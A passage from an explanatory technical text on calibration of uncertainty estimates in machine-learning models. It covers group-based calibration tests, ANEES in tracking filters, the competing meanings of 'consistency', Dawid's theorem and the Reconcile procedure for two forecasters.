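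Zhao and colleagues instead randomized the forecast. Their model reports a randomly drawn interval on each run, and across those draws the outcome falls below a stated quantile with the right frequency. This is much weaker than exact calibration. An extremely wide forecast can achieve it, averaging the draws destroys it, and the same person gets a different answer on every run.

A less ambitious approach is to consider groups instead of individuals. For a yes-or-no outcome, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a 95% interval for the average in a group of n cases, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The interval is the observed frequency plus or minus √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is about 4.3 percentage points for a group of 1,000.

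### Three conditions that can be tested

Three weaker forms of calibration use groups in this way. Average calibration treats the whole test set as one group:

E[(y − μ)²] = E[σ²].

Uncertainty-conditional calibration applies the same comparison to cases with the same stated uncertainty. For every value s that the model reports,

E[(y − μ)² | σ = s] = s².

Levi, Gispan and colleagues proposed this condition in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019). Pernot calls it "consistency" in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023), a use of the word that is unrelated to the consistency axiom.

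Feature-conditional calibration, or adaptivity, compares cases that share the value of a feature xⱼ, such as age:

E[(y − μ)² | xⱼ = v] = E[σ² | xⱼ = v] for every value v.

Each condition also has a version based on the z-score, z = (y − μ)/σ, in which the average of z² in the group should be 1. The two versions are equivalent when every prediction in the group has the same σ. Otherwise one can hold when the other fails, because only the z-score version divides each error by its own σ.

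Average calibration is a weak test because errors in opposite directions cancel. A model can be calibrated on average while understating the spread where it reports low uncertainty and overstating it where it reports high. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) calls this pattern the worst failure for safety, since users rely on the model most when it reports low uncertainty.

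Stated widths that are pure noise can still satisfy a common version of the average condition, which requires p% of all outcomes to fall below the stated p-th percentile. In an example by Levi and colleagues, the outcome follows a standard normal distribution. The model predicts a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and sets its width to the absolute value of a second, independent standard normal variable, regardless of the case. Because the ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows a Cauchy distribution, every stated percentile is exactly right overall.

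### Which condition implies which

If the predictions are also right on average for every set of features, exact calibration implies all three conditions. The expected squared error then equals σ² for every person, so the average expected squared error in any group chosen by features equals the group's average σ². If the predictions are not right on average, the conditions can fail. For example, the students with μ = 75 and σ = 3 meet the axiom, but their mean squared error is 234 rather than 9.

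Predictions can also pass the uncertainty-conditional test and violate the axiom. This would happen if the model had given those students σ = 15.3, because the inflated σ would cover the error in the predicted mean. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) criticizes the uncertainty-conditional test for allowing this and proposes a stricter condition for cases that share both μ and σ. The stricter condition catches the error, since students with a stated mean of 75 would turn out to average 90, but it needs more data because cases must be sorted by both variables. Whether the inflated σ is a fault also depends on its purpose, since developers of imperfect models often intend σ to cover the model's own errors as well as the scatter of outcomes.

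Both conditional forms imply average calibration, since the groups together make up the whole test set. It's still worth testing the average separately, as Pernot recommends, because estimates from small groups are less precise. With normal errors, a variance estimated from n cases has a relative standard error of about √(2/n). This is 2% for 5,000 cases, but 8% for each group if those cases are split into 15 equal groups.

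Calibration conditional on σ does not generally imply calibration conditional on a feature, or vice versa. The two are equivalent when feature values and σ values correspond one to one, because grouping by either gives the same groups. If the feature determines σ but several feature values share the same σ, feature-conditional calibration implies σ-conditional calibration, but not the reverse, because each σ group is a combination of feature groups.

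### Two groups and one σ

To see how the conditions differ, suppose a population has two equally large groups and the model predicts each group's mean correctly. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 3 in the second, but the model reports σ = √5 ≈ 2.24 for everyone.

The average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, which equals σ², so average calibration holds. Uncertainty-conditional calibration also holds, because everyone has the same σ. Levi and colleagues acknowledge that a single σ matched to the overall error passes their condition but gives no information about individual cases.

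The predictions fail feature-conditional calibration with respect to group membership, because the mean squared error is 1 in group one and 9 in group two, while the stated variance is 5 in both. With normal errors, a 95% interval extends 1.96 × √5 ≈ 4.38 on either side of the prediction. This is 4.38 standard deviations for group one, so about one in 85,000 of its outcomes falls outside the interval. For group two it is 1.46 standard deviations, so the interval covers about 86% of outcomes. Nearly all the outcomes outside the interval are therefore in group two, whose members get no warning that their predictions are less accurate.

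This conclusion depends on group membership being a recorded feature. If it isn't recorded and nothing in the data predicts it, the true variance given the features is 5 for everyone, and the same model is exactly calibrated. This is one reason it matters that the axiom includes the protected attributes a.

Testing every feature separately is not enough either. Suppose two yes-or-no features replace the two groups, all four combinations of answers are equally common, and the true standard deviation is 1 when the two answers agree and 3 when they differ. The people who give any one answer to either question are then an even mixture of those with standard deviation 1 and those with 3. A σ of √5 for everyone therefore passes all three conditions for both features, even though it is wrong for every person. Only a test of the two features together finds the problem. With enough features, testing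 them all together leaves one case per group, which brings back the original difficulty.

An analyst therefore has to choose groups. *On the Richness of Calibration* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2023) treats grouping as the main decision in designing a calibration score and shows formal advantages of grouping by features rather than by predictions. But features can be used to form many different groups. A life insurer could compare Alice with women of her age, people who share her blood pressure or people in her job, and may get a different death rate each time. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein point out that two models can both match the data on a large collection of such groups and still disagree about many individuals. The analyst can't test every large group instead of a list fixed in advance, because Zhao and colleagues extended their theorem to that case and the frozen worlds make the test fail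 there too.

### Pernot's six data sets

Pernot built six artificial data sets of 5,000 cases each to show which tests detect which faults. In data set A, the true outcome is a constant plus the square of a single feature, σ is proportional to the size of the outcome, and the errors are normal with standard deviation σ. Each of the other five changes one aspect of A. The third and fourth columns give the two versions of the average test, and both should be close to 1.

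| Data set | Change from A | Variance of errors ÷ average σ² | Variance of z | Uncertainty-conditional | Feature-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.98 | 1.02 | Yes | Yes |
| B | One typical σ with 10% random scatter | 0.97 | 1.02 | No | No |
| C | Same σ values, shuffled among the cases | 0.98 | 53.8 | No | No |
| D | Every σ doubled | 0.25 | 0.26 | No | No |
| E | Heavy-tailed errors with the same σ | 1.09 | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |
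| F | The same σ for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 | Same as average | Unclear |

Data set C shows why the z-score version is useful. Shuffling doesn't change the average of σ², so the data set still passes the first test. But some cases with large errors now have a tiny σ. An error of 6 is ordinary for σ = 3, but if the shuffle pairs it with σ = 0.2, z is 30 and z² is 900. A few such pairs are enough to raise the variance of z to 53.8.

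Data set B passes both versions of the average test, although its σ values differ only by noise, so cases with a higher σ have no larger errors than the rest. The σ values are all close to the right overall size, so large mismatches like those in C don't occur. A plot of actual against stated spread in 15 groups shows the fault only in the two end groups, so a quick look could miss it.

In D, the stated σ is wrong for everyone, but it still ranks the cases perfectly by uncertainty. A system that abstains on the most uncertain 10% would abstain on the same people as in A, and halving every σ would fully correct the data set. No similar correction works for B and C, because their σ values no longer contain the information about which cases are hard to predict.

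The errors in E follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled so that its standard deviation equals the stated σ. Every σ is therefore correct, but intervals that assume a normal distribution can still be wrong. The 50% interval contains about 61% of outcomes, while the 95% interval happens to be almost exactly right. An analyst who tested only the intervals might conclude that σ is wrong when the error is in the assumed shape.

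Data set F is the two-group example with a continuous feature. Pernot's summary of the design lists it as failing feature-conditional calibration, but it passes in the later tests. As described, F has to fail, because if the errors still grow with the outcome while σ stays fixed, the z-scores must spread out as well. The test results look like those of a data set in which the errors also have a constant spread.

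Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, found good average calibration without adaptivity in a neural network's predictions of atomization energy, the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms, for 13,885 molecules. The average of z² was 0.96, and in groups sorted by σ it stayed fairly close to 1 except for the 980 molecules with the highest stated uncertainty. But sorting by molecular mass showed that the network overstated its uncertainty for light molecules and slightly understated it for heavy ones. A chemist working only with heavy molecules would have had somewhat too much confidence in the predictions, and could not have found the reason from the overall average or the groups sorted by σ.

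### Yes-or-no outcomes

For a yes-or-no outcome, the probabilities p and 1 − p give the same σ, so a model's stated probability p̂ satisfies the axiom if it equals either one. If an applicant's true chance of repaying a loan is 0.9 and the model states 0.1, both probabilities give σ = √0.09 = 0.3, so the uncertainty estimate is exactly right even though the forecast is badly wrong. A system that abstains only when σ is close to its maximum of 0.5 would reject this applicant automatically.

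A test that uses the mean squared error detects the mistake, but one that uses the standard deviation of the errors does not. Among applicants with p = 0.9 and p̂ = 0.1, the error is 0.9 for nine out of ten and −0.1 for the tenth. The mean squared error is 0.73, far above the stated σ² of 0.09, so uncertainty-conditional calibration fails. But the standard deviation of the errors is 0.3, as stated, because subtracting 0.1 from every outcome doesn't change the spread.

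Rosenblatt and Witter's grouped test sorts people into five groups by σ and computes the standard deviation of the errors in each. A group made up only of these applicants would pass. If the group also included an equal number of people with the opposite mistake, p = 0.1 and p̂ = 0.9, the standard deviation would rise to 0.85 and the group would fail.

The mean squared error cannot detect miscalibration when p̂ = 0.5, because the error is either 0.5 or −0.5 and its square always equals the stated σ² of 0.25. A model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 therefore passes the uncertainty-conditional test on any data, even if every borrower repays. In that case the standard deviation of the errors is 0 instead of 0.5, so the grouped test would detect the fault.

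Comparing σ with the spread of the outcomes instead of the errors can make a good model look bad. Suppose every forecast is correct, and half of the people in the group with σ = 0.3 have p = 0.1 while the other half have p = 0.9. Half of the outcomes are then yes, so their standard deviation is 0.5. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) proves that when a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, outcomes pooled by stated uncertainty are at least as uncertain as stated. Using the errors avoids this problem because the squared errors average 0.09, which equals σ², in both halves of the group.

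## Other properties that go by the name of consistency

Researchers used the word "consistency" for several other properties before it became the name of an axiom, so "consistent uncertainty estimates" in a paper may refer to any of them. Some of these properties compare uncertainty estimates with errors, which makes them forms of calibration. Others compare models, answers or measurements with one another. Rosenblatt and Witter say in a footnote that they use the word only in the sense of their axiom.

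### Agreement between measurements

Pernot took the word from metrology, the science of measurement, where it describes results from different laboratories. Kacker, Kessel and Sommer (2010), in *Assessing Differences Between Results Determined According to the Guide to the Expression*, trace it to a test that the physicist Raymond Birge proposed in 1932. Suppose n laboratories measure the same quantity, and laboratory i gets the value xᵢ with a known standard deviation σᵢ. Birge's statistic is

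R² = Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1), with wᵢ = 1/σᵢ²,

where x̄ is the average weighted by wᵢ. If R² is well above 1, the values scatter more than their standard deviations allow and are inconsistent. Birge's test looks only for too much scatter, so laboratories that overstate their σ pass it easily.

Kacker and colleagues object that the uncertainty a laboratory states usually covers systematic effects as well as random scatter, so it can't stand in for a known σᵢ. They recommend a criterion called metrological compatibility. Two uncorrelated results with stated uncertainties u₁ and u₂ are compatible if

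|x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²) ≤ κ,

where κ is conventionally 2.

Suppose one laboratory reports a weight of 10.0 grams with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another reports 10.3 grams with an uncertainty of 0.5. The ratio of the difference to the combined uncertainty is about 0.6, so the results are compatible, although the uncertainties differ by a factor of five. Two similar learning pipelines whose values of σ differed this much would violate the axiom. If the laboratories report 10.0 and 10.5 grams, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, the ratio is 3.5 and the results are incompatible, even though the uncertainties are identical.

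Pernot compares a prediction with a reference value, which takes the place of a second laboratory's result. The reference may have its own uncertainty, which he combines with the model's as √(u₁² + u₂²). Otherwise, a model checked against imprecise measurements would look overconfident. His condition for consistency is uncertainty-conditional calibration. A pipeline that doubles every σ at every tree depth fails this condition but can still satisfy the axiom.

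### Tracking filters

Engineers who track moving objects make a similar comparison. A tracking filter combines noisy measurements into an estimate of an object's state, such as its position and velocity. It also reports a covariance matrix, which gives the variance of each component's error and how the errors vary together. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) defines a filter as consistent if its errors average zero and their actual covariance equals the reported one.

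The usual test is the average normalized estimation error squared (ANEES):

ANEES = (1 / (N·d)) Σₙ eₙᵀ Cₙ⁻¹ eₙ.

Here N is the number of runs, d is the number of components in the state, and eₙ is the difference between the true and estimated states in run n. With one component, each term is (e/σ)², so ANEES is the average squared z-score. With two uncorrelated components, an error of 3 meters where σ = 3 and an error of 4 meters where σ = 2 contribute 1 + 4 = 5, which is 2.5 after dividing by d.

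The expected value of ANEES is 1 for a consistent filter. A higher value means the filter is overconfident, and a lower value means it overstates its uncertainty. If the errors are also normal and the runs are independent, N·d times ANEES follows a chi-square distribution with N·d degrees of freedom, where N is the number of runs and d the number of components. With 50 runs and four components, the ANEES of a consistent filter falls between about 0.81 and 1.21 in 95% of experiments.

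Some papers don't divide by d, which makes the target d instead of 1. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports an average of 23.29 against a target of 4 for a drone tracker on a simulation testbed. That is about 5.8 on the ANEES scale, so the tracker's stated variances were about six times too small. No single value of the assumed measurement noise could correct this, because the filter ignored correlations between axes and the occasional very large errors in measured direction. A filter equally overconfident at every setting would satisfy the axiom.

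### How ANEES can be perfect when the estimates are wrong

*Weaknesses of the ANEES and New Calibration Measures for Multivariate Predictions* (Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck, 2025) describes two ways ANEES can equal 1 even when the stated uncertainties are wrong.

In the first example, a filter estimates a temperature in two runs. In run A, the stated variance is 100 times too large and the normalized squared error is 1/100. In run B, the stated variance is about half what it should be and the normalized squared error is 199/100. The two errors average exactly 1. Each is best read as an average over many repetitions, because even when the stated variance is correct, a single normalized squared error falls below 1/100 about 8% of the time.

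The errors cancel easily because the scale is lopsided. Overstated uncertainty can only move a value from 1 toward 0, while understated uncertainty can raise it without limit. A mild understatement in one run therefore offsets a huge overstatement in another. If a slightly different setting swapped the values for A and B, ANEES would still be 1, but the σ for each run would change by a factor of 14. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026), which tests a state estimator on 100 simulated dance motions, reports the percentage of time steps at which the normalized error lies within 95% limits. Values that are too low can't offset values that are too high in this percentage.

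The second failure involves bias, which an inflated σ can hide from ANEES just as it can from the uncertainty-conditional test. If the estimate is off by Δ on average and the stated variance is c times the true variance σ², the expected score is

ANEES = (1 + Δ²/σ²) / c.

This equals 1 whenever c = 1 + Δ²/σ². A stated variance ten times too large therefore hides a bias of three standard deviations. Walker and colleagues drew 50 samples from such a case and got an ANEES of 1.00.

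Walker and colleagues recommend checking whether the individual normalized errors follow a chi-square distribution. In this example they cluster too tightly, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 instead of 1.4. Averaging the raw errors would also reveal the bias, unless it was positive in some cases and negative in others. They also examined two alternatives to ANEES that compare the sizes of the actual and stated covariance matrices, and found that both miss the bias too. A third alternative, the noncredibility index, detects the bias, but only if given its size, which is rarely known.

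### Predictions that fit the outcomes in each subgroup

In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) call a yes-or-no prediction consistent if it fits the outcomes observed in a group. Their Fair Bayesian classifier sorts people into groups with identical recorded features. Everyone in a group must get the same label, so in a group of N people the number of predicted positives is either 0 or N.

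If T of the N people had a positive outcome, and all probabilities were equally plausible beforehand, the group's true probability follows a Beta(T + 1, N − T + 1) distribution. The classifier uses this to compute a distribution for the number of positives in a new sample of N people. A label is consistent unless its count (0 for the negative label, N for the positive) falls in the extreme tails of this second distribution.

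There are three possible results:

- **One label fits.** In a group of 737 bank customers, 5 took up an offer. A new sample could plausibly contain between 0 and 34 positives, so only "no" is consistent. A rival model, adjusted to improve its calibration across demographic groups, predicted "yes" for all 737.
- **Both labels fit.** If three of six people had a positive outcome, the sample is too small to rule out either label, and the classifier uses the broader groups to which the six belong.
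- **Neither label fits.** Of 126 defendants with the same recorded features in COMPAS, 45% reoffended. The group is large enough to rule out both 0 and 126, so the classifier abstains.

The classifier abstained on about 10% of people in COMPAS and 50% in a census-based data set on income. Unlike this classifier, the ensembles of Black and colleagues and of Cooper and colleagues abstain when their members disagree.

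The 126 defendants also show how this property differs from both axioms. A model that gives each of them a 45% risk at every tree depth has a stable σ of about 0.50, which matches the variability in the group. Yet neither label is consistent in O'Neill and Costello's sense. Conversely, their requirement applies only to labels, so it does not limit σ.

O'Neill and Costello describe their requirement as a stricter form of multicalibration, which is calibration within many overlapping groups at once. It covers more groups, but it allows large discrepancies. On the income data, they had to lower the significance level to one in ten million before any set of labels could meet the requirement in every group. One group consisted of 103 non-white married women in office jobs, 34 of whom had a high income. The requirement allowed any number of predicted positives from 2 to 67 in this group. The classifier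 predicted 10, while a decision tree and a neural network both predicted none.

On COMPAS, the classifier was 77.6% accurate for the people it labeled, compared with 68.7% for the best of three other classifiers on the same people. But it was scored on people whose outcomes it had already used, while the others had trained on 80% of the data. The 5,388 defendants form 1,485 groups, an average of fewer than four people each, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on new defendants.

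### Agreement on altered inputs

Consistency can also mean that a model gives the same answer when its input changes slightly. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Calibration*, turn this into a confidence score. They create T altered versions of an input x and set the confidence in class k to

cₖ(x) = (number of altered versions that the model assigns to k) / T.

Tao and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if its confidence in a label equals the share of altered versions of an input to which it gives that label. The definition does not involve outcomes. For example, if a network labels 90 of 100 altered versions of a photograph "cat", its confidence in "cat" should be 0.9.

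The score did improve calibration in the ordinary sense. For one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.5 to 1.3 percentage points, while temperature scaling, a standard correction, reduced it to 5.7. But Tao and colleagues chose the type and strength of the alterations to minimize this gap on separate labeled images, so the method relied on known outcomes. Their preferred version adds noise to the network's final class scores instead of the photograph. Apart from random variation, the new confidence then depends only on those scores and the chosen noise, so this version recalibrates the original output without gathering new evidence about the image.

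Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether agreement between a model's predictions on original and altered images helps identify wrong answers. They altered images in six mild ways, such as rotation and blur, and combined the resulting changes in label and confidence into one score. On ordinary images, this score detected errors less well than the model's highest class probability in every model family. For one family, it also took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Kalita and Singh explain that an alteration can change the label only if the top class's lead is small relative to the shift in the scores, and the original output already shows that lead.

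Agreement was more useful when the original output was misleading. Kalita and Singh tested how well different scores distinguished normal images from ones that an attacker had subtly altered. The AUROC, also called the c-statistic, was 0.83 for their score and 0.37 for the highest class probability. On retinal scans, however, many wrong predictions remained stable.

For language models, consistency often means how frequently a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 50 answers per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models (2025). On a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest model often gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, but that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. A smaller model, gpt-4.1-mini, gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate.

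These methods keep the model fixed, whereas the axiom concerns changes in training. Suppose a model predicts a 99% chance that a borrower will repay at one tree depth and an 80% chance at the next. The label "will repay" may stay the same under every small alteration at both depths, but σ rises from 0.10 to 0.40, which violates the axiom. If the model instead predicts 50.1% at every depth, σ does not change, although almost any alteration could reverse the label. The "self-consistency" of Cooper and colleagues involves retraining, but it measures whether the retrained models agree on the label, not on σ.

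### Convergence as data grow

In statistics, an estimator is consistent if it converges to the truth as the sample grows. For an estimate σ̂ₙ from n cases, this means that

P(|σ̂ₙ − σ| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞, for every ε > 0.

The standard deviation of outcomes in a group of people with identical features has this property if the outcomes are independent. O'Neill and Costello warn that a large group can be misleading when its data come from different times and places, because the estimate becomes very precise about an average that may not hold in new data. They therefore set a minimum variance for each group's estimated probability.

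Convergence guarantees nothing at a particular sample size. Suppose a method overstates σ by 500d/n points, where d is the tree depth and n is the number of students. Its estimates converge to the true σ at every depth, but with 100 students, moving from depth 4 to depth 5 raises every estimate by 5 points. With a million students, the same change adds 0.0005 points. A constant σ, by contrast, satisfies the axiom but converges to the truth only if it was right from the start.

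In *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, Patrone and Kearsley (2025) call a classifier self-consistent if its outputs jointly satisfy the law of total probability. Theorists call a measure of calibration consistent if it is near zero exactly when the predictions are close to calibrated.

### Which meanings are forms of calibration

| Property | What it compares | Type |
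|---|---|---|
| Consistency axiom | σ for the same person from similar pipelines | Agreement between models |
| Metrological compatibility | Measurements of one quantity, relative to their stated uncertainties | Agreement between results |
| Pernot's consistency | Errors and stated uncertainty, at each level of uncertainty | Calibration |
| Filter consistency, tested by ANEES | Errors and stated covariance, averaged over runs | Calibration, plus zero average error |
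| O'Neill and Costello's consistency | Labels and observed outcomes in each group | Related to calibration, but for labels |
| Consistency under altered inputs | One model's answers to nearly identical inputs | Agreement between answers |
| Self-consistency of a language model | Repeated answers to one question | Agreement between answers |
| Consistency of an estimator | An estimate and the truth, as the sample grows | Neither |

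## Whether calibration implies consistency

Exact calibration implies consistency, even though only the calibration axiom involves outcomes. If two similar learning pipelines both output the true variability for everyone, they must output the same σ. The weaker forms of calibration that researchers can test don't imply consistency, and consistency doesn't imply any form of calibration.

### The argument from a shared target

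The argument has three premises:

1. The true conditional variance, Var(Y | X = x), depends on the population and on the features in X. It doesn't depend on how a developer trains a model.
2. Every pipeline that uses those features estimates this same variance.
3. An exactly calibrated σ² equals it.

Suppose two pipelines report σ₁ and σ₂ for the same student and both are exactly calibrated. Then σ₁² = Var(Y | X = x) = σ₂², and because standard deviations can't be negative, σ₁ = σ₂. This argument holds even for pipelines as different as a decision tree and a neural network, so it supports a stronger requirement than the consistency axiom.

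However, both pipelines have to be calibrated. If a tree of depth 4 gives everyone the right σ and a tree of depth 5 doesn't, the pair can violate the consistency axiom. A poor consistency score therefore shows that at least one pipeline in the set has a problem, but it may not be the one the developer uses.

The calibration also has to be exact. In the earlier population of two equally large groups, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, one pipeline might report σ = √5 ≈ 2.24 for everyone while another reports 1 for the first group and 3 for the second. Both pass the uncertainty-conditional test, yet their estimates differ by 1.24 in the first group and 0.76 in the second. Analysts wouldn't need a separate consistency axiom if they could verify exact calibration. They can't, so a consistency check can find errors that the available calibration tests don't detect.

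### Estimates that are only roughly right

Real estimates are never exactly calibrated, so a version with room for error is more useful. By the triangle inequality,

|σ₁ − σ₂| ≤ |σ₁ − σ| + |σ₂ − σ|,

where σ is the true value. Two estimates that are each within ε of the truth can differ by at most 2ε. Conversely, if they differ by d, at least one of them is wrong by d/2 or more.

The trees of depth 4 and 5 gave one student σ = 5 and σ = 12. These estimates differ by 7 points, so at least one is off by 3.5 points or more. We can conclude this without observing any outcomes, but we can't tell from the difference alone which estimate is wrong. If the true σ is 5, only the second is wrong, but if it is 20, both are far too low.

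Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use an identity for squared errors that also shows what averaging can achieve. They apply it to predictions, but the algebra works for any target, including σ. With σ̄ as the average of the two estimates,

(σ̄ − σ)² = ½ [(σ₁ − σ)² + (σ₂ − σ)²] − ¼ (σ₁ − σ₂)².

If the true σ is 5, the estimates of 5 and 12 have squared errors of 0 and 49, which average 24.5. Their midpoint, 8.5, has a squared error of 12.25. Whenever two estimates differ, their midpoint has a lower squared error than picking one of them at random would give on average, although here the depth-4 tree's estimate of 5 is better still.

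### Why agreement proves nothing

The triangle inequality limits how far two good estimates can differ, but two matching estimates can both be wrong by any amount. If both trees give σ = 8, the true value could be 0 or 80.

Agreement doesn't even have to come from copying or from a trivial rule such as σ = 0 for everyone. Eaton and colleagues consider two developers who train separately, each on fresh data from the same population. Each trains k models and then combines them by linear regression, a technique called stacking. If R_k is the expected squared error of a stack of k models, the expected squared difference between the two developers' predictions is at most

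4 (R_k − R_2k).

This bound depends on how much the error would fall if the number of models doubled, not on how large the error is. For example, if going from 50 models to 100 would reduce the error from 0.200 to 0.195, two independent stacks of 50 have a mean squared difference of at most 0.02.

Eaton and colleagues show how little the two developers' agreement has to do with accuracy by imagining that nearly every trained model is useless but a rare one predicts perfectly. The error stays high until the stacks are large enough to be likely to include the rare model, but the two developers agree closely even before then.

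They prove a similar result for gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost. Under idealized assumptions about each training step, disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of boosting rounds. These theorems cover predictions, not σ, so they don't explain any particular consistency score. They do show that training models independently isn't enough to make their agreement evidence of accuracy. A developer learns from agreement only that the choice among the settings tried makes little difference.

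### Different features, different σ

Two models that use different features can both be right and still disagree. Suppose a lender knows only the income of a group of applicants, half of whom will repay. The correct probability is 0.5 and the correct σ is 0.5. A second lender also knows their employment history, which splits the group into two equal halves with repayment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. For every applicant, the second lender's correct σ is 0.3. The two variances are related by

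0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16,

where 0.09 is the variance that remains after the split and 0.16 is the variance between the two probabilities.

The statistician Philip Dawid gives a less clear-cut example in *On Individual Risk* (2014). Someone could estimate Karl's risk of failing an upcoming statistics exam as the share of his other exams that he has failed, or as the share of other students who fail statistics. Each estimate is reasonable for someone who has only that information, but the two will usually differ. Combining them requires a judgment about both Karl's ability and the difficulty of the exam, and Dawid writes that how to do this is "far from obvious".

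The consistency axiom avoids this problem because similar pipelines differ in one hyperparameter and receive the same features. But a hyperparameter can affect how many of those features a model uses. A tree of depth 1 splits people on a single feature, so it behaves like the lender who knows only income. Its σ may be right for each of its two groups and still violate the calibration axiom, which requires the right σ given all the recorded features. A deeper tree that properly uses more features should then produce a different σ.

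Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and questions whether there is a true value to estimate. In this account, every probability comes from choices about what to record about a situation and how to turn that record into a number. Even the odds at a roulette table are based on the assumption that nobody can use the wheel's motion to predict the outcome. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon beat those odds with a device that used this motion.

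Fixing the features settles what to record, but not how to turn it into a number. Höltgen calls forecasts calibrated on a finite set of events if they add up to the number of events that happen. If 50 of 100 applicants repay, a forecast of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, and so is a forecast of 0.9 for any 50 of them and 0.1 for the rest. On this view the first premise is false, so the argument from a shared target fails and the case for agreement has to rest on outcomes alone.

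### Dawid's theorem

*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) proves that two forecasters who meet a strict enough standard of calibration must agree in the long run, whether or not true probabilities exist.

An example in *On Individual Risk* shows that weak standards of calibration don't ensure consistency. Suppose wet and dry days alternate. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and another gives 100% or 0% and is always right. Both are calibrated overall, because half the days are wet, and both are calibrated among days with the same forecast. Yet their forecasts differ by 50 percentage points every day. A test on odd-numbered days alone would show that the first forecaster is miscalibrated there, because all of those days are wet.

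Dawid's standard extends this check to every subset of days that a computable rule can select in advance from the forecasters' information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If the subset is infinite, the average forecast on those days must approach the share of them that are wet.

To see why this forces agreement, suppose that forecaster P's probability exceeds forecaster Q's by more than 10 points on infinitely many days. If both forecasts are computable from the shared information, a rule can select exactly those days. P's average on them is more than 10 points above Q's, so the two averages cannot both match the share of wet days in the long run, as calibration requires. The same argument works for any gap, however small, so the difference between the two forecasts must shrink to zero. The probabilities they converge on depend on the information they share, and Dawid points out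 that forecasters with more information would converge on different ones.

For yes-or-no outcomes, forecasters who agree on the probability also agree on σ, so the theorem implies that calibration leads to consistency, but only in the limit of infinite data. Two forecasters could disagree for a million days and still meet the standard if they converged afterwards. An analyst also cannot apply the standard to a finite record, because some computable rule will always happen to select just the wet days in it.

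Forecasts that meet the standard may also not exist. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, by Belot, describes a case where it snows whenever the stated chance of snow is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. The forecaster then fails even a test that only separates forecasts below 50% from the rest. Belot proves that every forecasting system fails this test on typical sequences, in the topologist's sense of "typical", which doesn't mean "probable". For a lender whose applicants are independent draws from one population, this worry is minor, since nobody chooses whether to repay by looking at the forecast, but the restriction to infinite data is serious.

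### Reconciling two models on finite data

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein developed a version for finite data in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. As in Dawid's proof, the test uses the cases on which two models disagree. Their procedure, Reconcile, takes two models that predict probabilities and two tolerances, ε and α. Two forecasts must differ by at least ε to count as a disagreement, and α is the share of the population on which disagreement is acceptable.

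1. Find the cases on which the forecasts differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of the population.
2. Split these cases into those where model 1 gives the higher forecast and those where model 2 does.
3. In each group, compare each model's average forecast with the observed rate. Choose the model and group for which the group's share of the population, multiplied by the square of the gap, is largest.
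4. Shift that model's forecasts in that group by the size of the gap, and return to step 1.

For example, let ε be 0.1 and α be 0.05. Model 1 forecasts 0.7 and model 2 forecasts 0.3 on a fifth of the population, and they agree on everyone else. The observed rate in that fifth is 0.5. Both models are wrong by 0.2, so it doesn't matter which one the procedure corrects first.

| Stage | Model 1: forecast (σ) | Model 2: forecast (σ) | Fall in squared error |
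|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 (0.46) | 0.3 (0.46) | |
| First correction | 0.5 (0.50) | 0.3 (0.46) | 0.008 for model 1 |
| Second correction | 0.5 (0.50) | 0.5 (0.50) | 0.008 for model 2 |

Correcting the forecast from 0.7 to 0.5 for this fifth of the population lowers the mean squared error by the group's share times the square of the correction, 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. A direct calculation gives the same result. Half the group's outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so its mean squared error is (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29 with a forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 with a forecast of 0.5. The difference is 0.04, which lowers the error over the whole population by 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008.

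The consistency axiom would have missed this disagreement, because forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 give the same σ. Reconcile detects it by comparing the forecasts themselves.

#### What the procedure guarantees

Every correction reduces a model's squared error by at least αε²/16. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, after at most

16 (B₁ + B₂) / (αε²)

corrections, where B₁ and B₂ are the models' initial squared errors. At that point the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of the population, and neither is less accurate than at the start. With initial errors of 0.2 each, the limit in the example would be 12,800 corrections, although two were enough.

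In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) found that real models also need very few corrections. They ran the procedure 4,517 times on pairs of similarly accurate models for five data sets, including COMPAS. They set ε to 0.2 and α to 0.05, made the corrections on one part of the data and checked the results on another. Every run finished within seven corrections, while the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. In nearly all cases, no disagreements larger than ε remained.

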